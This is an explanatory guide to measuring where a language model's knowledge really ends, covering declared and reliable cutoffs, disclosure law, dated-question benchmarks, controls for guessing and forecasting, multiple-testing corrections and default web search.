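# How to measure what a language model knows past its declared training cutoff

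## What a knowledge cutoff is and why one model has several

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It gets its facts from the text its developer trained it on, so it has no information about events after training ends unless somebody supplies it. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the model's information stops. Many developers publish a cutoff date, usually as a month and a year.

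A language model rarely has full knowledge up to its cutoff date and none after it. Its training text comes from many sources that developers collected at different times, and its training runs in stages. The published cutoff can refer either to the newest document in the training text or to the last month that the model covers well. For some models, those two dates are half a year apart.

### How facts get into a model

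Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both required by EU law, each report more than ten trillion tokens of text, where tokens are words or word fragments.

At each position in the training text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. If many pages report that Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, many small adjustments make "NATO" a likely continuation of "In March 2024 Sweden joined". The fact is "in" the model only in this sense. A fact that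 appeared on only two pages may have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

Developers can train a model further after pretraining. Continued pretraining is more next-word prediction on new text. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding better answers over worse ones. Anthropic (2026) says Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and varied datasets, then underwent "substantial post-training".

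Each training stage uses its own data, with its own dates. Anthropic's training material for Claude Opus 5 includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and chats from users who allowed their use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on text generated by GPT-5.4 and other models, and partly on examples of office work that experienced professionals helped create. Any of this data can add newer facts to the parameters, so later stages can extend a model's knowledge past the end of its pretraining text, at least for some facts.

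A web search tool adds the text it fetches to the model's input for one conversation and leaves the parameters unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers likewise need not report retrieved text as training data unless the model actively learns from it. Measuring a cutoff therefore requires closed-book testing, in which answers come from the parameters alone. The cutoff still matters when a model has a search tool, because the model may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results, as *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out.

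### Perplexity

There are two main ways to find out what the parameters hold. One can ask the model questions, or one can measure how well it predicts a text of known date. The usual score for prediction is perplexity. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word after reading the first, and so on to the end. In practice researchers count tokens instead of words and average logarithms instead of multiplying. The logarithmic form, exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), gives the same number.

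A lower perplexity means that a text is less surprising to the model. In an example with invented figures, a model reading "Sweden joined NATO" gives "Sweden" a probability of 1/8, "joined" 1/4 and "NATO" 1/2. The product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as a random pick among four equally likely words. An older model, whose training text ended in 2021, gives the first two words the same probabilities but "NATO" only 1/16. The product is 1/512, so the perplexity is 8, twice as high because of one unexpected word.

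In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured a model's perplexity on successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for another source.

### The dates that "cutoff" can mean

The declared cutoff is the date at which the developer says that either the training data or the model's reliable knowledge ends. These two dates can differ. The end of the training data is a property of the dataset, set by the newest document even if only one document is that recent. The date through which knowledge is reliable is a judgment about the model, which may be much earlier than the newest document but can't sensibly be later. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through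 which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" as the end of the broader range of data.

A user can also ask the model for its cutoff. This self-reported cutoff can be badly wrong. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4, it gave a date a full year before the one that its developer, xAI, declares.

Testers find a measured boundary by testing the model on dated material and estimating where its performance falls. The result depends on the questions and on the rule for turning answers into a date, so two careful teams can get different months for the same model without either making an error.

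A model's release date also sets an upper limit on what it can know. Pęzik and colleagues treat this limit as hard for models whose weights (the file of parameters) can be downloaded, and as less reliable for models served over an API, an interface through which customers send text to the company's own machines. A published weights file doesn't change, so it can't contain anything that became public after release. But a company can keep an API model's name the same while training it further, replacing it with a newer version, adding recent facts to hidden instructions or switching on a search tool.

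OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and the European Commission has a schedule for updating summaries when a provider trains a marketed model on more data. Anthropic states that each of its model IDs is a pinned snapshot, meaning one fixed version, but for models before the 4.6 generation it also offers shorter aliases that point to a snapshot. A tester should record the full ID and the date of the test.

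The dates for Claude Sonnet 4 run from February 2023 to May 2025, when it was released. Anthropic's documentation lists March 2025 as its training data cutoff and January 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff. In July 2025, Anthropic still described the model's knowledge as most reliable up to March, but later changed that date to January. Pęzik and colleagues asked the model 1,713 questions about news events and found that its accuracy fell sharply for events from December 2024, after a milder drop in February 2023. These dates describe different things, so only the two for reliable knowledge conflict.

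### What developers publish

Among the large developers, Anthropic makes the most informative declaration, giving one date for reliable knowledge and one for training data. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives February 2025 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model came out on 15 October 2025, so its reliable knowledge ended about eight months before release. The gap between the two dates is six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two for Claude Opus 4.1 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both dates.

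Even so, it is easy to use the wrong cutoff. An Anthropic help page lists one date per model, always with the words "was trained on data up until". For Haiku 4.5 the date is July 2025, its training data cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the date is August 2025, its reliable knowledge cutoff, although its training data run to January 2026. By November 2026 the newer version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave one date, June 2026, for each of its four latest models and referred readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs behind it. The hub's entries for the three 5.5 models describe the training data without a date. June 2026 is probably the reliable cutoff, but this is a guess based on Haiku 4.5, whose reliable cutoff Anthropic has listed simply as its "knowledge cutoff".

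OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026. Although the date is exact to the day, it leaves unclear whether April is the month of the newest document or the last month of good coverage.

Many developers publish no cutoff date. In *How Stale Is Your AI?*, Jozefiak (2026) checked the vendors' own documents for 20 current models from eight companies and, as of 16 September 2026, had a published cutoff for ten of them. None of the listed models from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had one. Practice differs even within one company. Google gives a date for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Jozefiak could not establish one for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. A blank in the list means only that Jozefiak found no date, and the developer may still have published one. The entries below combine Jozefiak's list with Anthropic's own pages.

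| Model | Declared cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | February 2025 (reliable knowledge), July 2025 (training data) | 15 October 2025 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | None found | 2 December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | May 2026 (both) | 24 July 2026 |
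| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | None found | 3 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | None found | 13 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

The gap between declared cutoff and release ranges from about two months for Claude Opus 5 to thirteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so you cannot work out a missing cutoff by subtracting a typical delay from the release date.

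### What the law requires

The European Union and California now require developers to publish when they collected their training data, but not the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, using the European Commission's template. One field is for the month and year of the latest data collection, and whether training continues on new data after that. Another is for the first and last month of web crawling. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with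 fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

These summaries give loose dates. OpenAI reports that its crawl for GPT-5.5 ran to December 2025 and that it collected some data no later than February 2026; the model reached the EU market on 23 April 2026. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports data collection up to July 2026, which is the month of the model's release and two months after the training data cutoff in its documentation. The most likely reason for the gap is that the declared cutoff describes only the main body of text, while the EU field covers everything, including feedback and post-training material. A collection date also differs from a publication date, since a page that a crawler fetched in July 2026 may be ten years old. The EU date is therefore only an upper bound on the date of the newest document, and for Claude Opus 5 that bound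 is hardly earlier than the release date. Providers can be more specific, as in the summary for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), where the same field opens with a separate entry for the pretraining dataset.

Not every model has a summary yet. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (text at FindLaw, 2025) requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post the period over which they collected the data in their datasets, a notice if collection is ongoing, and the dates they first used the datasets. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documents, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and the law firm expects smaller developers to copy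 their approach. xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. The trial court denied a preliminary injunction, and the case went to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). The Knight Institute filed a brief there in support of transparency on 22 July 2026 (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

### Who needs the boundary

People who rely on a model for facts that change need the early end of the range, the date up to which they can trust it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. Pęzik and colleagues found a real case when they asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers calls for action. The model answered from older, laxer US standards and gave no sign of doubt, although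 the EU had made that value its limit in February 2024. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) raises the same worry about medicine, where users may treat the stated cutoff as a safeguard.

People who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, need the training data cutoff rather than the earlier reliable knowledge cutoff. They worry about contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. For example, a programming task from April 2025 is newer than Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff but older than its training data cutoff, so the model may well have trained on the solution.

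The date of the latest training data matters even more to people who test forecasting by asking a model to "predict" events that have already happened. A single article that reports the outcome can be enough to cause look-ahead bias, a gain that comes from knowing what happened next. A tester who relied on the declared cutoff of Claude Opus 5 would assume the model had not seen events of June 2026, but Anthropic was still collecting some of the training data in July.

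## Writing questions that only a reader of later news could answer

A dated question is about a fact that became public at a known time and that nobody could reliably have inferred before then. If a model answers most such questions from March but hardly any from June, its knowledge probably ends somewhere in between. But if a model can guess half of the June answers, it will seem to have been trained on news from June. And if the June questions are harder than the March ones, the score will fall even for a model trained on everything published that month.

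Pęzik and colleagues built the question set LLMLagBench from news reports. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about Chinese and US finance. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a question set built from US economic figures, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

| | LLMLagBench | FinCutBench | FinDendro |
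|---|---|---|---|
| Material | News from 11 British and US outlets | Research reports, economic indicators, market prices | Economic series, share prices, Federal Reserve decisions |
| Period | January 2021 to October 2025 | January 2023 to September 2026 | January 1999 to September 2026 |
| Size | 1,713 questions | 9,000 questions | 2,226 facts |
| Density | About 7 a week | 200 a month | 4 a month before 2021, about 17 since |
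| Answers | Free text, "I don't know" allowed | Four options | Four options, three for Federal Reserve decisions |
| Score from blind guessing | Near zero | 25% | About 27% |

### Gathering the material

The questions need sources with reliable dates. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by topic within each day. The stories they selected had each appeared in ten outlets on average. Wide coverage matters because the tester can't infer anything about dates from a wrong answer about a fact that few pages reported.

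The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted 8,415 candidate questions from these stories. The researchers checked every candidate by hand and kept 1,713, about one in five. Two British outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, supplied half of the accepted questions. A date measured with this set therefore applies to the kinds of events that British and US newspapers cover, and it could differ for other subjects, such as Polish politics. The team plans a Polish version.

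FinDendro began with a pool of 20,972 facts. Qian and colleagues sampled it thinly before 2021 and densely afterwards, because the cutoffs of the models they had in mind fall between 2021 and 2025. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of questions, since the older facts show how well the model does on material it certainly had the chance to learn, and the dense recent ones help locate the point where its accuracy drops.

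Question sets also go out of date. The questions in LLMLagBench stop in October 2025, so it cannot locate a knowledge boundary in 2026. Li and colleagues add each month's question set in the middle or later part of the following month.

### Dating a fact by when it became public

Li and colleagues distinguish between the period a figure describes, the date it came out, and the date named in the question. The US inflation figure for July 2024 came out in August 2024, so their question about it belongs to the August set. A model whose training text ended on 31 July could not have read the answer.

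Wrong dates shift the measured boundary in the direction of the error. The July inflation figure, for example, is published in August. If a tester files it under July, a model with complete knowledge up to 31 July will miss a "July" question, and its boundary will look too early. If a tester files a fact under June when it was already public in April, a model that knows nothing after April can answer the "June" question, and its boundary will look too late.

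The date of a news story doesn't reliably show when the answer to a question became public. Pęzik and colleagues accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census, because the census records became public only in January 2022. They rejected a question from February 2022 about Volodymyr Zelensky's role in the Ukrainian version of the film *Paddington*. The invasion of Ukraine had put the role back in the news, but the fact that he voiced the bear had been public for years.

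Agencies revise economic statistics, so articles written at the time contain the first figure and later articles may contain a corrected one. Qian and colleagues scored every answer against the value first published, taken from an archive of old data releases. They also reversed later stock splits to recover the share prices people saw on the day. If they had used today's figures, a model trained only on the original reports would have lost points for correctly giving the figures in those reports.

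When estimating where a model's knowledge ends, however, FinDendro dates each fact by the period it describes. June inflation figures come out in July, so this can place the boundary about a month too early for some series. The error matters little when results are quarterly, but it would matter if they were monthly.

Exact release dates are sometimes missing. For Chinese monthly indicators, Li and colleagues assumed that each month's figure was public by the end of the following month. They also concede that professionals may have seen some facts before their recorded release dates.

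### Drafting and checking

Language models now do much of the drafting. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to write the 70 questions a month that come from securities research reports. The model first identifies a fact and the evidence for its timing, then writes the question, the correct answer and three wrong ones. A separate run of the same model, without access to the first conversation, rereads the evidence and checks the result. Ordinary software generates the other 130 questions from data series, and an independent calculation confirms the answers.

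A question must specify everything that could change its answer. It should name the month instead of using "last month." A question about inflation must specify whether the change is over a month or a year, and one about an exchange rate must specify whether the figure is the monthly average or the last day's value. The wrong options need the same units and precision as the right one, so that a model can't identify the answer by its format.

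People should still read the drafts. Despite detailed instructions, DeepSeek-V3 proposed questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which is always 5 May. In the expert review of FinCutBench, three experts examined 126 finished report questions from three months. A majority approved every question, and all three agreed on 122. But they also approved every first draft in their sample, so the review did not test whether the automatic check would catch a bad question. It also left out the questions that software generates from data series. Two reviewers of FinDendro likewise approved all 50 facts they examined.

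### Rejecting what a model could guess

Li and colleagues have a useful test for this step. If a reader could work out the answer without anything that became public in the target month, using earlier knowledge, the calendar, institutional rules, announced plans or a long-term trend, the question should be dropped.

The examples that Pęzik and colleagues published show how this works for news:

| Subject of the question | Answer | Decision |
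|---|---|---|
| Eileen Gu's total score in the Big Air event at the 2022 Winter Olympics | 188.25 | Accepted |
| Date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive | 20 November 2022 | Accepted |
| Date of the actor Adan Canto's death | 8 January 2024 | Accepted |
| Date on which Rosh Hashanah began in 2022 | 25 September 2022 | Rejected |
| Date of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral | 19 September 2022 | Rejected |
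| Winner of the 2021 Grand National, from a story of April 2022 | Minella Times | Rejected |

A calendar gives the date of Rosh Hashanah decades ahead. Nobody could predict the date of the Queen's funeral before she died, but officials announced it more than a week before the ceremony. The horse race took place a year before the story appeared.

Some questions fall between these cases, such as one that stayed in LLMLagBench about who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model with no knowledge of the match would be right half the time, because there are only two players. Asking for the score instead easily fixes this, as in an accepted example about a match between Andy Murray and Matteo Berrettini.

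You can test for guessing directly by giving the questions to models whose training data predates the answers. Li and colleagues did this with four versions of Qwen2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba, and their accuracy was generally close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. This is good evidence that the wording doesn't give away the answers. It is weaker evidence that a newer model couldn't guess correctly by picking an answer close to last month's figure, because the older models weren't trained on that figure either.

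One of FinCutBench's sample questions can be answered correctly without later news. It asks for US inflation over the year to July 2024 and offers 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.9%. The rate for June was 3.0%, so a model whose training data included that figure but nothing later would have good reason to choose 2.9%, the closest option and the correct answer.

### Two controls for numbers that barely move

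Qian and colleagues measured how often this kind of guess succeeds. For each numerical fact, they offered four values, spaced by roughly the series' typical monthly change. They randomized where the true value ranked among the four, so that a model would gain nothing by always choosing a middle value. They then applied a simple strategy they call persistence, which is to choose the option closest to last month's value.

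If the options lie a distance s apart, persistence is certain to be right whenever

|this month's value − last month's value| < s/2

because the true value is then still the nearest option. This happens for 47% of the numerical facts, almost twice the 25% expected from blind guessing. Qian and colleagues leave those facts out when they measure knowledge. Of 1,893 numerical facts, 1,007 remain: 715 economic figures and 292 share prices.

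A suitable question is "What was US inflation in June 2023?", with the options 2.8%, 3.0% (correct), 3.2% and 3.4%. Inflation was 4.0% in May, so assuming that it stayed close to that level leads to the wrong answer, 3.4%. A model that picks 3.0% has either learned the figure or guessed luckily.

Once the easy facts are dropped, persistence fails on every remaining numerical fact, so a model that relies on it would score zero on them, well below blind guessing. A model could therefore do worse than chance just after its knowledge ends, when its last figures are still nearly current, and the drop in its score might look a little sharper than it is. This is probably better than letting persistence keep the score up for another month or two, but a low score in those months shows only that the model lacks the knowledge.

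Federal Reserve decisions need a different control. Each month has one of three outcomes: the Fed raised its target rate, lowered it or left it unchanged. "Unchanged" is right in 78% of the 333 months, so a model that always gives that answer would look well informed. Qian and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share correct among raises + share correct among cuts + share correct among unchanged months) / 3

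A model that always answers "unchanged" gets (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or one third. Combining the two groups gives the score to expect from guessing on all 1,340 remaining facts:

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The balance works best over long periods. Rates changed in only about 73 of the 333 months, and a single quarter contains just three decisions, often with the same outcome. A test of a short window has to rely mostly on economic figures and share prices.

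Neither control rules out every informed guess. Qian and colleagues point out that a model can still answer correctly by extending a trend. If inflation has fallen for six months, a model can reasonably guess that it will fall again in the seventh.

### Free answers or multiple choice

When a model has to write its own answer and doesn't know it, it usually scores close to zero, so a fall in its scores is easy to see. LLMLagBench gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points according to how well it matches the reference answer. On Pęzik and colleagues' public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 averages above 1 for most months of 2021 to 2023 and exactly 0 for every month from February to October 2025.

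The drawback is that someone or something has to grade the text. Pęzik and colleagues again used DeepSeek-V3, and compared its grades with those of two people on 500 questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect), was 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other. That is good but leaves room for errors. For example, the boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. An older model asked for the date may reply that he is still alive, and the grader may give this answer high marks because it was reasonable to believe.

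A further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2 got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its boundary, through lucky guesses and grading errors. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about events of 2025 and got them all wrong. So even with free-form answers, the score a model gets without knowing the answers depends on how willing it is to guess.

Multiple-choice questions need no grader, but with four options, a model that only guesses will score 25% on average. Guessing also adds noise. For a month with 200 questions, the standard error of a 25% score is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points, so a model that only guesses will often score anywhere from 19% to 31%. This hardly matters for a strong model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 37.0% on FinCutBench's questions for January 2025, before its accuracy fell, which leaves little room for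 a visible drop. Adding options helps. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) uses eight, which lowers the average score from guessing to 12.5%.

The strongest argument for forced choice is that cautious models decline questions they could answer correctly when "I don't know" is an option. Li and colleagues gave five models the same questions from January to September 2026 twice, once with four options and once with "I don't know" added as a fifth. GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8% of the questions correctly when it had to choose. With the extra option, it declined 96.4% of the time, and its accuracy over all questions fell to 3.5%, although 98.4% of the answers it did give were correct. A tester who allowed "I don't know" and counted only correct answers would conclude that Astra knew almost nothing about 2026.

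Forced choice clearly works better for a model like Astra. Open questions may show the drop more clearly for a weak model that answers freely. A tester with time for both can test the same facts in each format.

### News, prices, sports results and software versions

News covers the widest range of subjects, and many pages report each major event. But a human has to judge whether a headline was predictable, so LLMLagBench grew slowly compared with its pool of stories.

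Questions based on prices and other data series take far less work to write. Software can produce thousands of them, with exact dates and answers that anyone can recalculate. But few pages mention what a share cost on a particular day, and if a model never learned the prices, its accuracy won't fall at the cutoff. In FinCutBench, accuracy on questions about the movements of individual assets showed no significant fall for six of the nine models that had a measurable boundary overall. Questions about the economy and public policy gave a boundary date for eight of the nine. Stronger models do better on prices. On FinDendro's share-price questions, GPT-5 was right 59% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

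The measured boundary can also depend on the type of fact. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for broad market movements and August 2026 for the economy and policy. Someone who plans to use a model for one kind of question should measure its boundary with questions of that kind.

Sports results have exact dates and wide coverage. CutoffBench, a public test that Pęzik and colleagues describe, uses them and financial series, and marks each answer right or wrong. Scores and times make better questions than winners, particularly when there is a strong favorite.

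Software versions also have precise release dates, and they suit models that people use for programming. A model that knows version 4.1 of a package can guess that 4.2 followed, but exact release dates and details of what changed are harder to guess. Shankar used package versions to check an unexpectedly early boundary for Claude Opus 5, which came from a quiz built from Wikipedia's day-by-day lists of events. Recall of package versions also suggested an early boundary, which makes it less likely that the choice of news questions caused the result.

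### When harder questions look like a boundary

Accuracy can fall because the mix of questions changes, even if what the model knows stays the same. Suppose a model always correctly answers 90% of questions about famous events and 30% of questions about obscure ones. In a month with 24 questions about famous events and 6 about obscure ones, it scores 78%. In a month with 9 about famous events and 21 about obscure ones, it scores 48%. If the second mix continued for the rest of the year, the drop would look very much like the end of the model's knowledge.

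LLMLagBench's questions for August 2021 seem to be unusually hard. Of the first 18 models in the leaderboard's data, 16 scored lower on August than on either July or September. Claude Opus 4.5, released four years later, averaged 1.69 on July, 1.14 on August and 1.61 on September. The two exceptions are weak models that had few points to lose. The dip clearly doesn't mark the end of the models' knowledge, because scores recover in September and so many models share it. But a tester who looked at only one model, with questions that ended in August, could easily think it did.

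February 2023 is harder to judge. Many models in LLMLagBench show a mild drop long before the sharp one, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two may correspond to different stages of training. But for 11 of the 35 models, from nine developers, the first drop falls on 19 or 26 February 2023. It would be odd for nine companies to end a training stage in the same week. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the researchers found no boundary before June 2024, also fell from 1.61 in February 2023 to 1.11 in March, then recovered to 1.54 by May. Harder questions from March onward would explain at least part of this. Or many developers may have used the same public collection of text, whose coverage thins out at that point. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

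The best precaution is to fix the mix of questions in advance. Each month of FinCutBench has 70 questions from research reports, 30 from economic indicators and 100 from market data. Half of these 200 questions are in Chinese and half in English, and they are split evenly among four subject areas. LLMLagBench keeps the weekly number of questions roughly steady but describes no quotas for subject or source.

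Quotas can't keep difficulty exactly constant, because two questions of the same type may differ greatly in difficulty. Even with FinCutBench's fixed mix, the old Qwen2.5 models' scores fell by between 3.3 and 4.5 percentage points from the first four months of the tested periods to the last four. These models could not have learned the answers for any of those months, so the later questions were probably a little harder to guess. This drop is small compared with GPT-6 Astra's fall of 50.2 points, but it matters more for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fell by only 10.1 points while the old models fell by 3.9 on the same questions. More than a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's apparent loss of knowledge may therefore come from the questions.

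## Running the questions and ruling out guesses, forecasts and web search

Li and colleagues date the end of GPT-6 Astra's financial knowledge to June 2026, two months after its declared cutoff. A correct answer about an event that late counts as knowledge only if the model got it from its parameters. The model may instead have guessed or forecast the answer, or the fact may have been public earlier than the tester assumed. The answer may also have come from a search tool or from text the provider put in the hidden part of the prompt. Finally, a lenient grader may have marked a wrong answer correct.

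A tester who checks for guessing, forecasting and web search can usually rule them all out with a score on a few hundred questions, but not with a single correct answer.

### Luck

If a month has 200 four-option questions, all about facts that became public after the declared cutoff, a model that guesses every time will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. It will get 61 or more right slightly less than 5% of the time, so 61 is the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for scores above chance.

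If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, its expected score is

200 × (k + (1 − k)/4) = 50 + 150k

A model that knows 10% of the facts will average 65 correct answers and reach 61 about three times in four. A model that knows 5% will average 57.5 and reach 61 only about three times in ten. A score below 61 is therefore weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the month.

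Pooling questions from several months makes a small amount of knowledge easier to detect. With 600 questions from three months, guessing gets 150 right on average, and the bar for passing is 169. A model that knows 5% of the facts and guesses the rest averages 172.5 correct answers and will pass about two times in three.

Asking the same 200 questions three times doesn't have this effect, because a guessing model may well pick the same option each time. Li and colleagues ask every question three times, but they average the three replies into one score per question before testing anything.

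The 5% error rate applies to a single test. Suppose a tester checks each of the twelve months after the declared cutoff and takes the last month with a significant result as the boundary. If the model knows nothing about any of those months, there is still a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance that at least one passes and the tester places the boundary too late.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twelve months, each month is tested at 0.42%, and the passing score rises from 61 to 68. This makes real knowledge harder to detect, and the model that knows 10% of the facts will pass only about a third of the time. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.05/12, the next strongest at 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

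Li and colleagues use Holm's correction when they test every date at which a model's accuracy might have dropped. They also correct for repeating the analysis as they add data. Their first test covers the release month and the twelve months before it. If they can't establish a clear drop, they add six earlier months and test again. The error allowance for test j is 0.05/(j(j + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests they run. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the second test found a clear drop, with a corrected p-value of 0.54%.

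### Forecasts and facts that were public early

A significant score rules out luck, but a model can beat 25% by forecasting well. GPT-5.4's accuracy declined smoothly around its cutoff instead of dropping at once. Shankar thinks this is partly because the model could forecast some events and partly because its training data contained relatively little about the most recent ones.

Careful question writing removes the questions that are easiest to forecast. To see how much forecasting remains, a tester can add questions about the months after the model's release. If the weights are downloadable, a score above chance on these questions must come from forecasts, clues in the wording or a search tool. This check probably understates how much forecasting raises scores for the first month or two after the cutoff, because the near future is easier to predict than events half a year away.

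A tester should also check that the model answers correctly about periods its training data certainly covered. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models a date and asked which way the market had moved, usually 20 times for each month. Jia's measured boundary is the last month in which a model's recall rate is above 10%. Three small Llama models kept "recalling" outcomes for months far beyond their training data. But even for earlier months, they gave the right direction only 43% to 50% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for GPT-5.5. Jia therefore reports no boundary for the three small models.

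The usual sign that a fact was public earlier than assumed is that older models know it too. Suppose four old models answer the same 200 four-option questions. If they guess independently, all four will be right on about 0.8 questions on average (200/256). Models from one family tend to make the same guesses, so the real number will be higher, but it is still worth searching for earlier reports of any fact that all four get right.

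### Control models

A control model is an older model whose training ended before the tested facts became public. Its score shows how many questions a model can answer correctly without knowing those facts, which makes it a better baseline than the theoretical 25% for random guessing on four-option questions. If control models answer 30% of a month's questions correctly, a model with no newer knowledge should get about 60 out of 200, and a score of 61 is not evidence of newer knowledge.

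Li and colleagues used their four Qwen2.5 models, which range from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as controls for five newer ones. They subtracted the controls' average fall in accuracy over the test period from each newer model's fall on the same questions:

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall of the controls | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 3.9 | 46.3 (42.2 to 50.5) |
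| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8 | 3.3 | 43.5 (39.2 to 47.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.8 | 4.5 | 30.3 (26.1 to 34.4) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.9 | 3.7 | 10.2 (6.3 to 14.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 (2.0 to 10.5) |

All five differences are clearly above zero, so questions being harder to guess can't explain the whole fall for any of these models. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's loss of knowledge could be as small as 2 points.

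Another test used a control model to account for guessing. Li and colleagues asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share, and counted an answer as right if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 40.3% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 29.7% for results published after its boundary. The control, Qwen2.5-72B, could not have known the results in either period, but its accuracy also fell, from 14% to 4%, because the later figures were harder to guess. After subtracting the control's fall, only 0.7 points of Haiku's fall remain as evidence of lost knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 87.3% to 31.3%, and 46.7 points of that fall remain after the same correction.

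Old control models are worse forecasters than the models under test. The ideal control is a recent, strong model whose knowledge stops just before the tested period, but testers rarely have one. Scores from old models also can't show whether the questions shift from famous events to obscure ones, because a model that knows neither will score about 25% on both. To check for that shift, testers need a newer model that could have learned the answers for every month. If its score falls in the same month as the tested model's, the questions are the likely cause.

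### Search that is on by default

A model with a search tool can answer questions about last week. Whether it has one depends on which product or API the tester uses, even within one company. As of May 2026, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, searches the web by default, and the user has to set search to "disabled" to turn it off. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, the results normally come from an index of stored pages, or from the live web if the user has given Codex full access to the machine. In OpenAI's Agents API, search is off unless the developer adds the tool, and asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on, according to OpenAI's *web search* page.

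Telling a model that it can't search doesn't turn off the search tool. Li and colleagues ran their GPT models through Codex with a prompt stating that no tools or internet search were available. Their results suggest that the models didn't search. A model that looked up its answers would do about as well on the last months as on the first, yet GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 points. An out-of-date search index could produce a similar fall, but it wouldn't explain why Astra declined to answer 96.4% of the 2026 questions when it was allowed to.

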